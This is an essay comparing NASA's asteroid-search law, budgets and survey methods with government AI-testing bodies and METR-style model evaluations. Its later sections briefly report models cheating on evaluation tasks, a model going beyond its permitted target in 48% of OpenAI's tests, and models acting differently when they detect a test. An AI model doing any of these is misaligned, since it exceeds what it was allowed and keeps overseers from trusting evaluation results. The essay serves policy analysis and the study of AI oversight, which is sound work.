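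The Chelyabinsk explosion did not change the survey's target. The asteroid was far smaller than 140 metres, so NASA could have completed the whole survey and still missed it. In 2017 Congress asked NASA to assess what a search for smaller objects would take, but it left the legal limit at 140 metres. Chelyabinsk led to a better office and more paperwork, whereas the Jupiter impacts had helped produce a search goal even though they injured nobody. The injuries at Chelyabinsk do not seem to explain this difference. By 2013 a law already existed, and it was easier to strengthen the organisation carrying it out than to reopen the argument about what that organisation should look for.

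AI has now had alarming events too. In September 2026, several US senators were working on a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Cyber incidents had raised fears that developers were losing control of their models, but people close to the talks said the main motive for the bill was the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, a frontier developer. In November, members of both parties formed a group to write AI safety laws, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026).

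These events are harder to interpret than a comet hitting a planet. Anyone with a decent telescope could see the marks on Jupiter. A resignation is one person's testimony, and the best evidence about a cyber incident is usually on the computers of the company involved. Experts may disagree about whether an incident shows a model escaping control or an ordinary security failure. The asteroid history suggests that these events will matter most if somebody already has a specific proposal for lawmakers to adopt.

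### How governments came to test AI

Governments set up offices to test AI much faster than they set up a search for asteroids. ChatGPT, which introduced most of the public to modern AI, came out in November 2022. A year later, at a summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute the same week, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency.

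Neither office was established by legislation. Ministers created the British institute within a government department, and it relied on developers to give it access. The American one worked with companies that had volunteered to share information about their models. This was a sensible way to start quickly, since legislation might still not have passed. But a later government can change such an office without passing a law. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

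By autumn 2026 the American office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny division with no permanent head, a budget about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and no recent publications. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began to ask why the office had stopped publishing reports on AI systems.

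The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in an article published by ABC News, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House outright, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Supporters argue that the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the president. They may be right, but NASA's asteroid search teams have never needed the president's attention to publish their counts.

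The companies' side of the arrangement is still voluntary at the federal level. In September 2026, the president announced a pact that asks leading developers to police themselves (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). The administration has not said how it will check whether they do.

Congress may give the centre a firmer legal basis. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write it into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, by coincidence the same annual figure as in the 2005 asteroid bill. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody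 yet knew how much the centre needed.

That uncertainty follows from the order in which Congress is working. It defined the job of finding asteroids in 2005 and gave the office responsible a legal basis seventeen years later. Once NASA knew what size of asteroid to look for, what share of them to find and by when, engineers could work out which telescopes it needed and what they would cost. For AI, a centre already exists, and Congress is debating its name, budget and headcount before deciding how much testing it should do. A law would still be useful because it would make the centre harder to rename or dissolve, but it would not give anyone a way to judge whether the centre was succeeding.

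Neither the British nor the American body has a target as easy to check as "90% by 2020". The European Commission's AI Office has a stronger legal position than either, because the EU's AI Act allows it to evaluate general-purpose models, but the Act doesn't require it to evaluate a specific share of them by a specific date.

### Drafting a target for AI

A legislature could copy the structure of the 2005 Act fairly closely. For example, it could require the American centre to test nearly all frontier models before their developers use them internally. Internal use matters because a company's staff or AI agents may rely on a model for months before its public release.

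| Part of the law | Asteroids, 2005 | A draft for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Asteroids and comets at least 140 m across, on orbits near Earth's | Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power |
| Share | 90% of the estimated population | 90% of the models that developers start using internally each year |
| Date | End of 2020 | Every year from 2029 |
| Who is responsible | The head of NASA | The head of the testing centre |
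| What counts | Finding, tracking and describing the object | Testing for help with weapons, cyberattack and acting without oversight, before internal use |
| Reports | Two, then annual from 2017 | Annual and public from the start |
| Money | None | A fixed sum for each year |

The definition of the object is the weakest part. Asteroids don't change size to avoid a survey with a 140-metre threshold, but a developer can train a model with slightly less computing power than the limit, or keep improving an old model without ever declaring a new one. Computing power is also only a rough guide to ability, and engineers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. Congress could let the centre revise the limit every year to keep the definition current, but that would make one year's percentage hard to compare with the next and give companies a reason to lobby over the revisions.

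Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed, but a model that a company keeps to itself may leave no public trace. The centre would have to calculate its 90% from a list that the developers supplied, and a developer would raise that percentage by leaving a model off the list. In place of the astronomers' population estimate, the centre would need some independent check, such as records of large purchases of computing power or protected reports from employees.

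Even if 90% of models really were tested, the remaining tenth could contain most of the danger, because a developer might hold back a model precisely for being unusually capable. Asteroid surveys are less prone to this problem, since astronomers miss asteroids that are dark or badly placed, which has little to do with whether they will hit Earth. The number of AI models is also small. If companies produced twenty such models in a year, the centre could skip two and still meet its target, and those two might be the ones most worth testing. It would be better to require tests of every model more capable than any the centre has already tested, and to apply a percentage only to the rest.

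Counting tests would also encourage quick ones. Measuring an orbit well is a well-defined task, and another astronomer can repeat the calculation, but "testing" an AI model could mean an afternoon of standard questions or two months of specialists trying to draw out dangerous abilities. The law would need to specify a minimum amount of time and access, and the centre would need enough staff to meet that minimum. Without enough staff, the centre would delay companies' launches and come under intense pressure to hurry.

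The head of the centre would also be answerable for a target that developers could stop the centre from meeting. Asteroids have no owners who could refuse NASA access, so it made sense to place the whole duty on NASA. An AI target would be unfair, and probably useless, unless companies also had a duty to hand over their models in time.

Public annual reports are the easiest part to copy, and they would do some good even if the percentage were badly designed. When the American centre stopped publishing in 2026, members of Congress could ask why. If the law had set a reporting date, they could also have said that the centre was breaking the law.

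## Where the money came from

For several years after the 2005 law, NASA spent very little on the asteroid search the law required. The budget grew once the human spaceflight program and a laboratory in Maryland also had a use for asteroids.

### From $4 million to $150 million

*How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) traces the budget year by year. Dreier is chief of space policy at The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. Until 2009 NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search, about 0.02% of its budget and less than it spent on travel for headquarters staff. The money paid for time on ground-based telescopes. In 2010 the White House asked for five times as much. Congress provided little of the increase at first, but met the next year's request in full.

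| Fiscal year | White House request | Final budget | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | $3.7 million | Nothing |
| 2011 | $20.8 million | $7.8 million | A plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | $20.4 million | The same plan |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | $40.5 million | A plan to bring a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2017 | $50 million | $60 million | Money from Congress for a deflection test |
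| 2019 | $150 million | $157 million | NASA's own request for the deflection test |

Much of the later growth went on things other than searching. In 2019, $98 million of the $157 million was for DART, a spacecraft that NASA later crashed into an asteroid to change its orbit, and $59 million was for observations. By 2025 the planetary defense programme as a whole was much bigger than in 2014, but the observation budget had fallen to $41 million, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. That is almost exactly what NASA had in 2014, and prices had risen by about a third since then, so there was less money in real terms for telescopes and orbit calculations.

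### Astronauts and a laboratory in Maryland

The case for a search was no stronger in 2010 than in 2005, so Dreier looks for a political explanation. In 2009 a panel reviewing NASA's human spaceflight plans concluded that the programme to return astronauts to the Moon was unsustainable. The panel suggested a near-Earth asteroid as one of several places astronauts could go instead. The next budget request cancelled the Moon programme and asked for a much larger asteroid search, partly because the search might find destinations for astronauts. Later in 2010 President Obama told NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025.

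In its budget request for 2014, NASA proposed using a robotic spacecraft to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could explore it. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid, and it gave this as one reason to double the search budget.

Dreier explains DART's funding differently. He thinks lawmakers probably wanted to keep work going at the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, part of Johns Hopkins University. The laboratory was finishing a spacecraft to study the Sun and had no other planetary mission to manage. Congress began funding DART, which the laboratory would manage, in 2017, two years before NASA formally requested money for it. The timing fits Dreier's explanation, but he is inferring the lawmakers' motives.

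The Planetary Society's later slides, *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, sum up this history in a rule: "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". Comets and near misses led Congress to order studies and set targets, but most of the money came when NASA asked for it. The budget figures support this for 2012 to 2016, when Congress gave the search only what the White House requested.

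The budget doubled the year after the Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013, an apparent exception, but Dreier doubts that the explosion caused the increase, because the White House had already settled on the $40 million request when the asteroid arrived. Congress finished the 2014 budget long after the explosion, so the explosion may still have made lawmakers readier to approve the request, though they added nothing to it.

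The National Research Council's 2010 report, which set out how larger budgets could improve the search, is another possible explanation for the increases, and Dreier gives it some of the credit. The report came out within months of the spaceflight review, and NASA cited both the report and its own plans for astronauts when it asked for more money, so the timing of the first increase cannot show which mattered more. The plans for astronauts better explain the second increase, because the report was several years old by then and NASA had just proposed to fetch an asteroid.

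The Inspector General's office credits the 2005 law with the expansion. The law gave NASA an official reason to search when money became available, but it does not explain why nothing happened for five years. The search did not depend on the astronauts for long. In 2017, NASA dropped its plan to fetch an asteroid. Observation spending fell from $43.9 million to $35 million the next year, but then rose to $59 million.

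### What the auditors found

In 2014 the Inspector General's auditors found one official managing a loose collection of research projects. NASA then set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office and gave it more duties and many times the money. In May 2025 only one full-time civil servant was running the office, still with help from a contractor, and other employees worked there part-time. Since 2016 the office had averaged the equivalent of about four and a half full-time staff, and it had 42 tasks to oversee under NASA's planetary defense strategy.

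The auditors trace part of the problem to the office's place within NASA's science directorate, whose main purpose is exploration. Finding dangerous asteroids is a public service, and many planetary scientists consider it less valuable than research. It has often lost out to missions such as the Mars rovers in competing for money.

NASA knew about these problems. In July 2023 its policy office drafted a study of how the agency organised planetary defense, but never released the draft because the office expected senior managers to object. Two months later the planetary defense office wrote its own assessment, which proposed a more senior post for its head and two new positions, but nobody had acted on it by January 2025.

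The telescopes and other facilities that NASA used for its surveys were also old, averaging more than 21 years, and the Pan-STARRS survey needed to replace two cameras. Discoveries of objects above 140 metres fell from nearly 500 in 2014 to about 400 in 2024. Weather and other factors also affect the count, so a lack of money may explain only part of the decline.

The most expensive consequence of unsteady funding was the delay to NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA is building to find near-Earth objects. NASA did not give the project the money it requested for 2021. NASA had expected the project to need $174.2 million for 2023, but it received $90 million. Engineers had to postpone work and renegotiate contracts, which added $136 million. The estimated cost rose from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and the launch moved from 2026 to no later than June 2028. Early estimates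 for spacecraft tend to be too low, so better funding might not have prevented all of it, but the auditors attributed much of the increase to the shortfalls.

### NEO Surveyor and the proposed cuts

The telescope has since moved ahead of schedule. In May 2026 NASA (2026) was assembling and testing it for a launch no earlier than September 2027, and by late October NASA (2026) had the sunshade ready.

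NEO Surveyor also survived two attempts by the White House to cut NASA's science budget by nearly half. Congress rejected the first in January 2026 (The Planetary Society, *NASA is funded. Now what?*), and the White House tried again in April. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) counts 53 missions that would probably end under the new proposal, but NEO Surveyor is not among them. Dreier notes that the White House also kept the Dragonfly mission and the Roman space telescope, which were close to launch too. NEO Surveyor may therefore have been spared because it was nearly finished rather than because anyone gave special weight to protecting Earth. In May the House Appropriations Committee proposed $283.7 million to keep its launch on schedule (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*).

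The bigger financial risk comes after NEO Surveyor launches. In its budget request for 2026, NASA (2025) asked for $304.2 million for planetary defense, of which $266.3 million was for NEO Surveyor. It projected that the total would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028. Some of that fall is natural, because operating a telescope costs much less than building one. But the auditors warned that NASA had no funded mission to follow NEO Surveyor and no detailed long-term plan to justify one.

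Money from Congress also does not always reach scientists. In September 2026 NASA was on track to award its fewest science grants in 15 years, even though its science funding had held steady, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, September 2026* (2026). NASA had increased the size of a typical grant, and the office that runs the grants had reportedly lost about a fifth of its staff. These figures cover all of NASA's science, but the asteroid surveys also depend on grants and the staff who process them.

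### What governments spend on testing AI

Britain's AI Security Institute has the more secure budget of the two main government testing bodies. DSIT, the government department that runs it, planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025–26 and £60 million a year from then until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). The money is meant to "maintain current operations". Four years of planned funding gives the institute more certainty than NEO Surveyor had, but a fixed sum loses value to inflation, and the institute will have to test much more capable models with it.

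The American centre, CAISI, has far less. The statement that accompanied Congress's January 2026 spending deal allowed "up to" $10 million for it, according to Federal Budget IQ. The same statement called for at least $55 million for all AI research at the standards agency that houses the centre. In July the agency's head also became the centre's acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

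The centre's maximum funding is about a quarter of NASA's asteroid observation budget, and the British institute gets roughly twice that budget. Both sums are very small compared with what developers spend. A single large AI data centre costs billions of dollars, so $10 million would pay for less than 1% of one.

An inspector does not need as much money as the industry it inspects, but AI developers' wealth makes testing their models more expensive. Evaluators need enough computing power to run long tests on the newest models, and they must compete with the developers for staff. NASA also has trouble replacing retiring telescope specialists, but it does not have to outbid an industry it monitors.

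### How much would be enough?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has tried to calculate how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Starting from the value that US regulators put on preventing a death, he concludes that society should spend a substantial fraction of the economy. Even a thousandth of the American economy would be about $30 billion a year, or 3,000 times CAISI's maximum. Monitoring would be only part of that spending, because Jones's estimate covers everything that might reduce the risk.

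Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a commentary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares this answer with what governments have actually spent on asteroids. She puts the yearly chance of an impact that might end civilisation at 1 in 700,000. A smaller impact, able to cause mass casualties in one region, has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening somewhere on Earth and a 2% chance of hitting the United States if it does. Together these give a yearly risk to Americans of about 2.4 in a million. She guesses that US spending since 2015, which she generously puts at $3 billion, has cut that risk in half. Over ten years the reduction comes to 12 in a million, for a population of 340 million:

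implied value of one life = $3 billion ÷ (340 million × 0.000012) ≈ $0.75 million

Jones's benchmark is $7.5 million, so by this calculation the United States has spent about a tenth of what his method would recommend.

Chevalier calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it is very sensitive to its assumptions. The formula treats a regional impact in the United States as if it would kill every American. Counting only the impacts that might end civilisation raises the figure to about $1.2 million. The formula also uses the risk from before anyone had searched for asteroids, although NASA had found 90% of those above 1 km by the end of 2010. Spending after 2015 could reduce only the remaining tenth of that risk, which raises the figure to about $12 million, well above Jones's benchmark. If people in other countries count too, the figure drops to about $0.5 million.

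Whether America has spent too little on asteroids therefore depends largely on whose lives its government is trying to protect. This supports the other part of Chevalier's argument, about free-riding. Every country benefits when any country finds or deflects an asteroid, so each has a reason to let others pay. She estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and that most other countries spend almost nothing. Public support has done little to change this. About six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, yet planetary defense gets a little over 1% of NASA's budget.

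Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse with AI. If rich countries restrained its development, others could profit by pressing ahead, which would restore some of the risk. Free-riding should be less of a problem for monitoring than for restraint, because one country could afford to fund monitoring alone, as the United States largely did with asteroids. But that country would still need access to models developed elsewhere.

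### Who should pay for an AI monitor

The asteroid search benefited from its connection with human spaceflight because both needed the same facts. Anyone planning to visit an asteroid has to know its real size and orbit, so NASA's human spaceflight managers had no reason to want the catalogue to look better than it was. AI monitoring could attract similar support. Intelligence agencies want to know what foreign models can do, and a hospital or bank that buys a model wants to know when it will fail. These organizations could help pay for staff and testing tools that would also be useful in looking for abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

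Allies also have their own priorities. The plan to fetch an asteroid needed a small one, but the 2005 law was about large ones. An intelligence agency might insist on keeping results secret, and a bank has little reason to care whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

CAISI's mission is more troubling because it includes promoting the industry whose products the centre tests. In March 2026 the standards agency NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas, which included supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy and encouraging the use of American AI abroad. An office with those goals has a reason to play down findings that would put off customers. It could do so without falsifying anything, for example by testing Chinese models harder than American ones or taking longer to publish bad news about an American company.

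An office that wants American AI products to succeed also has a reason to find their faults before customers do, since customers are more likely to adopt AI they trust. This incentive works well for faults that customers would notice, but badly for abilities that are useful to customers and dangerous to everyone else, which are the kind that catastrophe monitoring is supposed to find.

Charging developers for the tests would be fair, since they create the risk and can easily afford it. But if a developer chooses its tester and pays it directly, one that finds serious problems may not get the next contract. A legally required fee that the government collects from every frontier developer would be much safer, because no single company could withhold it after a bad result. The companies could still lobby together for a lower fee, and the tester would still depend on them for access.

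A separate budget line would be easier to arrange. In 2018 NASA moved its asteroid work out of a general research account and gave it its own line, alongside Mars exploration. Outsiders could then see how much NASA planned to spend on it and notice any cut. For CAISI, Congress could start by changing "up to" to "no less than". A separate line makes it harder for an agency to spend the money on something else, but it does not make the budget grow, as Britain's flat £60 million shows.

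Outside auditors have a mixed record at NASA. Officials used the 2014 audit to justify creating the planetary defense office. In 2020 the Inspector General recommended asking Congress for money to finish the 140-metre survey, and NASA later committed funding to NEO Surveyor. But the auditors made much the same complaint about staffing in 2025 as in 2014.

They also told the public about the study that NASA's policy office had withheld. An AI monitor needs this scrutiny even more, because outsiders cannot check its results the way astronomers can check asteroid observations with their own telescopes. Auditors with access to unpublished findings could determine how many models the centre had tested, how long it had spent on each, and whether a company or the White House had asked it to change or delay a result. They should report to Congress as well as to the Commerce Department, because the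 department has an interest in selling American AI.

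## How the search works, and what an AI search would count

An asteroid can go from an unexplained dot in a photograph to an entry in the world's catalogue within half a day, without anyone first deciding that it looks dangerous. Testing an AI model takes longer and depends much more on the tester's judgement, and the result goes out of date sooner.

### From a dot to an orbit

Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky more than once, and software picks out the dots that have moved against the stars. The NASA-funded ATLAS survey covers the entire sky every night with 30-second exposures, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025).

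Most of the dots are asteroids in the main belt between Mars and Jupiter, which never come near Earth. Surveys remove the ones already in the catalogue. A program called digest2 then scores each remaining dot on how closely its motion resembles that of a near-Earth object, and those that score 65 or more out of 100 go on the Minor Planet Center's public confirmation page. This rule catches 98.4% of the near-Earth objects, according to *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026), but 31.8% of the candidates on the page turn out to be something else. Accepting these false candidates is sensible because each one wastes a little telescope time, while a real near-Earth object that nobody follows up may disappear for years.

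Observers around the world watch the page and look for each candidate where it should appear next. Small telescopes are often good enough. An independent astronomer in Japan, using a telescope with a 26 cm mirror, was among the first to confirm 2024 YR4, an asteroid that later led to an international warning. Once the sightings agree, the Center names the object. Software does this without human help for about half of new objects.

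A few hours of observations show an asteroid's path only roughly, because many orbits fit such a short stretch of it. Analysts calculate the best-fitting orbit and the range of others that the observations allow, and later sightings narrow that range. Astronomers also search old photographs for the asteroid, since one reliable position from years earlier can remove most of the uncertainty.

NASA's centre, ESA's centre and NEODyS, a service in Italy, then separately calculate whether the asteroid would hit Earth in the next hundred years on any of the remaining orbits. Trying orbits at random would take an enormous amount of computing, since an impact with a one-in-a-million chance might not turn up even once in a million tries. *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment* (Roa, 2021) describes a shortcut that monitoring systems have used for about twenty years. An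 asteroid's position is usually much less certain along its path than to either side, so the possible orbits lie close to a single line. Software follows imaginary asteroids spaced along that line and checks the gaps between them for any orbit that ends at Earth.

The shortcut works less well when something besides gravity is pushing the asteroid, such as the heat it gives off. Analysts have usually gone back to random sampling in those cases, but Roa and two colleagues have devised a method that can handle them with less computing.

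### Why the probability often rises before it falls

Picture the line of possible positions at the moment when the asteroid crosses Earth's path. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, but its gravity pulls in some objects that would otherwise narrowly miss, so the target is effectively about 16,000 km wide. If the line runs through Earth and every position on it is equally likely, then:

impact probability = 16,000 km ÷ length of the line

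A line 1.6 million km long gives an impact probability of 1%. If new observations shorten it to 500,000 km and Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If the next observations shorten the line again and it no longer covers Earth, the probability drops to zero.

A rise to 3.2% is evidence of a coming impact, but weaker evidence than it looks. If a hundred asteroids each have a 1% chance of hitting Earth, and all their lines shrink to 500,000 km, about 69 of the lines will no longer cover Earth. The other 31 asteroids will each have a 3.2% chance of hitting, and we should expect only one of them to hit.

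In practice the line shortens in small steps, so the public mostly sees the probability rise. If one night's observations shorten the line by a tenth, there is a 90% chance that Earth is still on it and the impact probability rises from 1% to 1.1%. Otherwise it drops to zero. Real cases are more complicated because positions near the middle of the line are more likely than those at the ends, but *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) gives the same explanation for the early rise. The probability for 2024 YR4 climbed to 3.1% in this way before it fell to almost zero.

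Analysts can forecast how an asteroid's impact probability will change. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, simulated future observations and found that the probability would probably end up below 0.1% but could pass 20% in the worst case. Officials who have seen such a forecast are less likely to mistake an ordinary rise for a sign that something has gone wrong.

### How many asteroids are missing

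Nobody can count undiscovered asteroids directly, so astronomers estimate their number from repeat sightings. A telescope sweeps the sky without regard to the catalogue, and astronomers then check how many of the objects it saw were already there:

survey completeness = objects already known ÷ all objects seen

If 90 of 200 objects in the sweep are already known, about 45% of the population has probably been found. NASA's August 2025 count of 11,373 known objects above 140 metres would then imply a population of about 25,000. With only 200 objects in the sweep, chance alone means the true share could easily be anywhere from 38% to 52%, and the population anywhere from 22,000 to 30,000.

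The method also assumes that every object is equally easy to see, as *NEOMOD* (2023), a model of the near-Earth population, points out. Suppose there are 500 bright asteroids and 500 dark ones, and earlier surveys have found 400 of the bright ones but only 50 of the dark ones. The true completeness is 45%. A new survey sees 200 bright asteroids, of which 160 are already known, and 20 dark ones, of which two are already known. That makes 162 known objects out of 220, so the formula gives 74%. The estimate is too high because the old and new surveys both find bright asteroids more easily than dark ones.

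An asteroid's orbit can also make it hard to see. If its orbital period is synchronized with Earth's, it may be badly placed for observers every time it returns. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) examines this effect.

Astronomers correct for these biases by simulation. They invent a population of asteroids, calculate which ones past surveys would have seen, and compare the result with the real catalogue. *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, 2023) used this approach and estimated that surveys had found about 38% of asteroids above 140 metres. That agreed with an estimate from repeat sightings and was slightly below the 42% the US government published the same year.

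The estimates are much worse for small objects, because telescopes rarely see the same one twice. *NEOMOD* estimates that objects roughly 10 metres across hit Earth every 30 years on average, while an earlier estimate was every 18 years. Astronomers can also count these impacts from the fireballs they make in the atmosphere. According to *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (2026), that count differs by about a factor of ten from the rate that a later version of the NEOMOD model implies.

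### What two new telescopes will add

NASA's planned space telescope, NEO Surveyor, will detect asteroids by their heat. This should reduce the bias against dark asteroids, which reflect little sunlight but are warm because they absorb so much of it. The telescope will also be able to look closer to the Sun than ground-based telescopes usually can. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (2023) gives an expected completeness of 82% for asteroids above 140 metres after five years, while Grav expects about 76%. The NASA Office of Inspector General reports that the mission aims to reach the legal goal of 90% after 10 to 12 years of operation. That would be in the late 2030s, compared with around 2060 at the recent pace.

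The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has a much larger telescope meant for many kinds of astronomy. It will typically photograph each patch of sky twice in a night, 30 minutes apart, and return to it three or four nights later. In a simulation for *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025), Rubin's survey found about 72% of near-Earth objects above 140 metres and 91% of those above 1 km.

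A catalogue of distant objects is less useful if it omits the next asteroid to hit Earth. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) therefore simulates only asteroids that will hit.

| Diameter of the asteroid | Share that Rubin finds before impact | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Over 140 m | 79.7% | More than a year for 39.0% |
| 50–140 m | 50.3% | More than a year for 10.1% |
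| 20–50 m | 26.8% | Typically weeks |
| 10–20 m | 10.5% | Typically weeks |

Small asteroids are bright enough to see only when they are close to Earth, and one may pass before Rubin has observed it often enough to work out its orbit. A network of smaller telescopes that scans the whole sky more often could catch some of the asteroids Rubin misses.

Rubin will also make it harder to decide what to follow up. The confirmation page works well today partly because astronomers already know nearly all the main-belt asteroids that current surveys can detect. Rubin will detect much fainter ones, and *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* warns that under the present scoring rule most of Rubin's candidates would be unknown main-belt asteroids. The paper proposes a score that would cut the share of false candidates on today's page from 31.8% to 22.1% without losing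 any more real ones.

### How evaluators test a model

AI evaluators start from a way a catastrophe might happen and choose an ability it would require. The nonprofit METR focuses on the ability to work for a long time without supervision, which a model that escaped human control would need.

The next step is to build tasks. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. According to METR (2026), about 85% of them are private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

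Evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step they call elicitation. A language model by itself only produces text, so they connect it to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run programs, read the results and try again. METR chooses a scaffold using a small practice set of tasks and fixes failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated to get a high score, and they check that the limit on its text was high enough for it to finish. In theory the runs take about a day, but with repairs and restarts the whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

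For comparison with people, METR pays professionals with an average of five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to the model's results. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

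A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work, and models usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

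### What the 2026 results can and cannot tell us

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting then that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and there were too few long ones left to show where it would fail. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

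METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In the full title, they also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The trend is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

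Much of the uncertainty comes from the human times. METR estimated in March that correcting for errors in them might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also took failed human attempts into account, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were consistently off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable any one model is.

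Even the trend needs careful interpretation, because multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. An AI system that progresses from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks has therefore improved much less than one that progresses from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both increases are tenfold.

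We also don't know how far the results apply outside the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derived from METR's work were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may arise because he had to extrapolate METR's results to newer models, but METR agrees that models do worse on messy work than on its tidy tasks.

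That is less reassuring for catastrophic risk than for jobs. An office report can be bad in ways that software can't detect, but an attempt to break into a network either works or fails, which makes it more like METR's test tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score shows that the model is at least as capable as the test can measure, but not how much more capable it might be.

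Evaluators can also test what a model tends to do. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability.

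### A search with no denominator

Astronomers can estimate a survey's completeness, the share of all asteroids it has found, because they can estimate how many asteroids exist. AI evaluators can list the dangerous abilities they have found in a model, but they can't estimate completeness because nobody knows how many there are to find.

AI evaluators could try the repeat-sighting method. Suppose two teams separately search one model for ways it could help an attacker. If the second team finds 20 and nine of them are already on the first team's list, the asteroid formula estimates that the first list is 45% complete. But the teams would have to agree on when two findings are the same, which astronomers can settle by comparing orbits. The two teams would also tend to find the same easy things, especially if they had learned the same methods, and this would make the estimate too high. Astronomers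 can correct for this bias because they know how a dark asteroid would look through a telescope, but nobody can simulate how hard it is to find an ability that nobody has thought of.

The exercise could still be useful if evaluators used it only to show that a search is incomplete. Shared blind spots make completeness look too high, so a small overlap between the teams' findings would be good evidence that much remained to be found, while a large overlap would be little evidence that the search was nearly complete.

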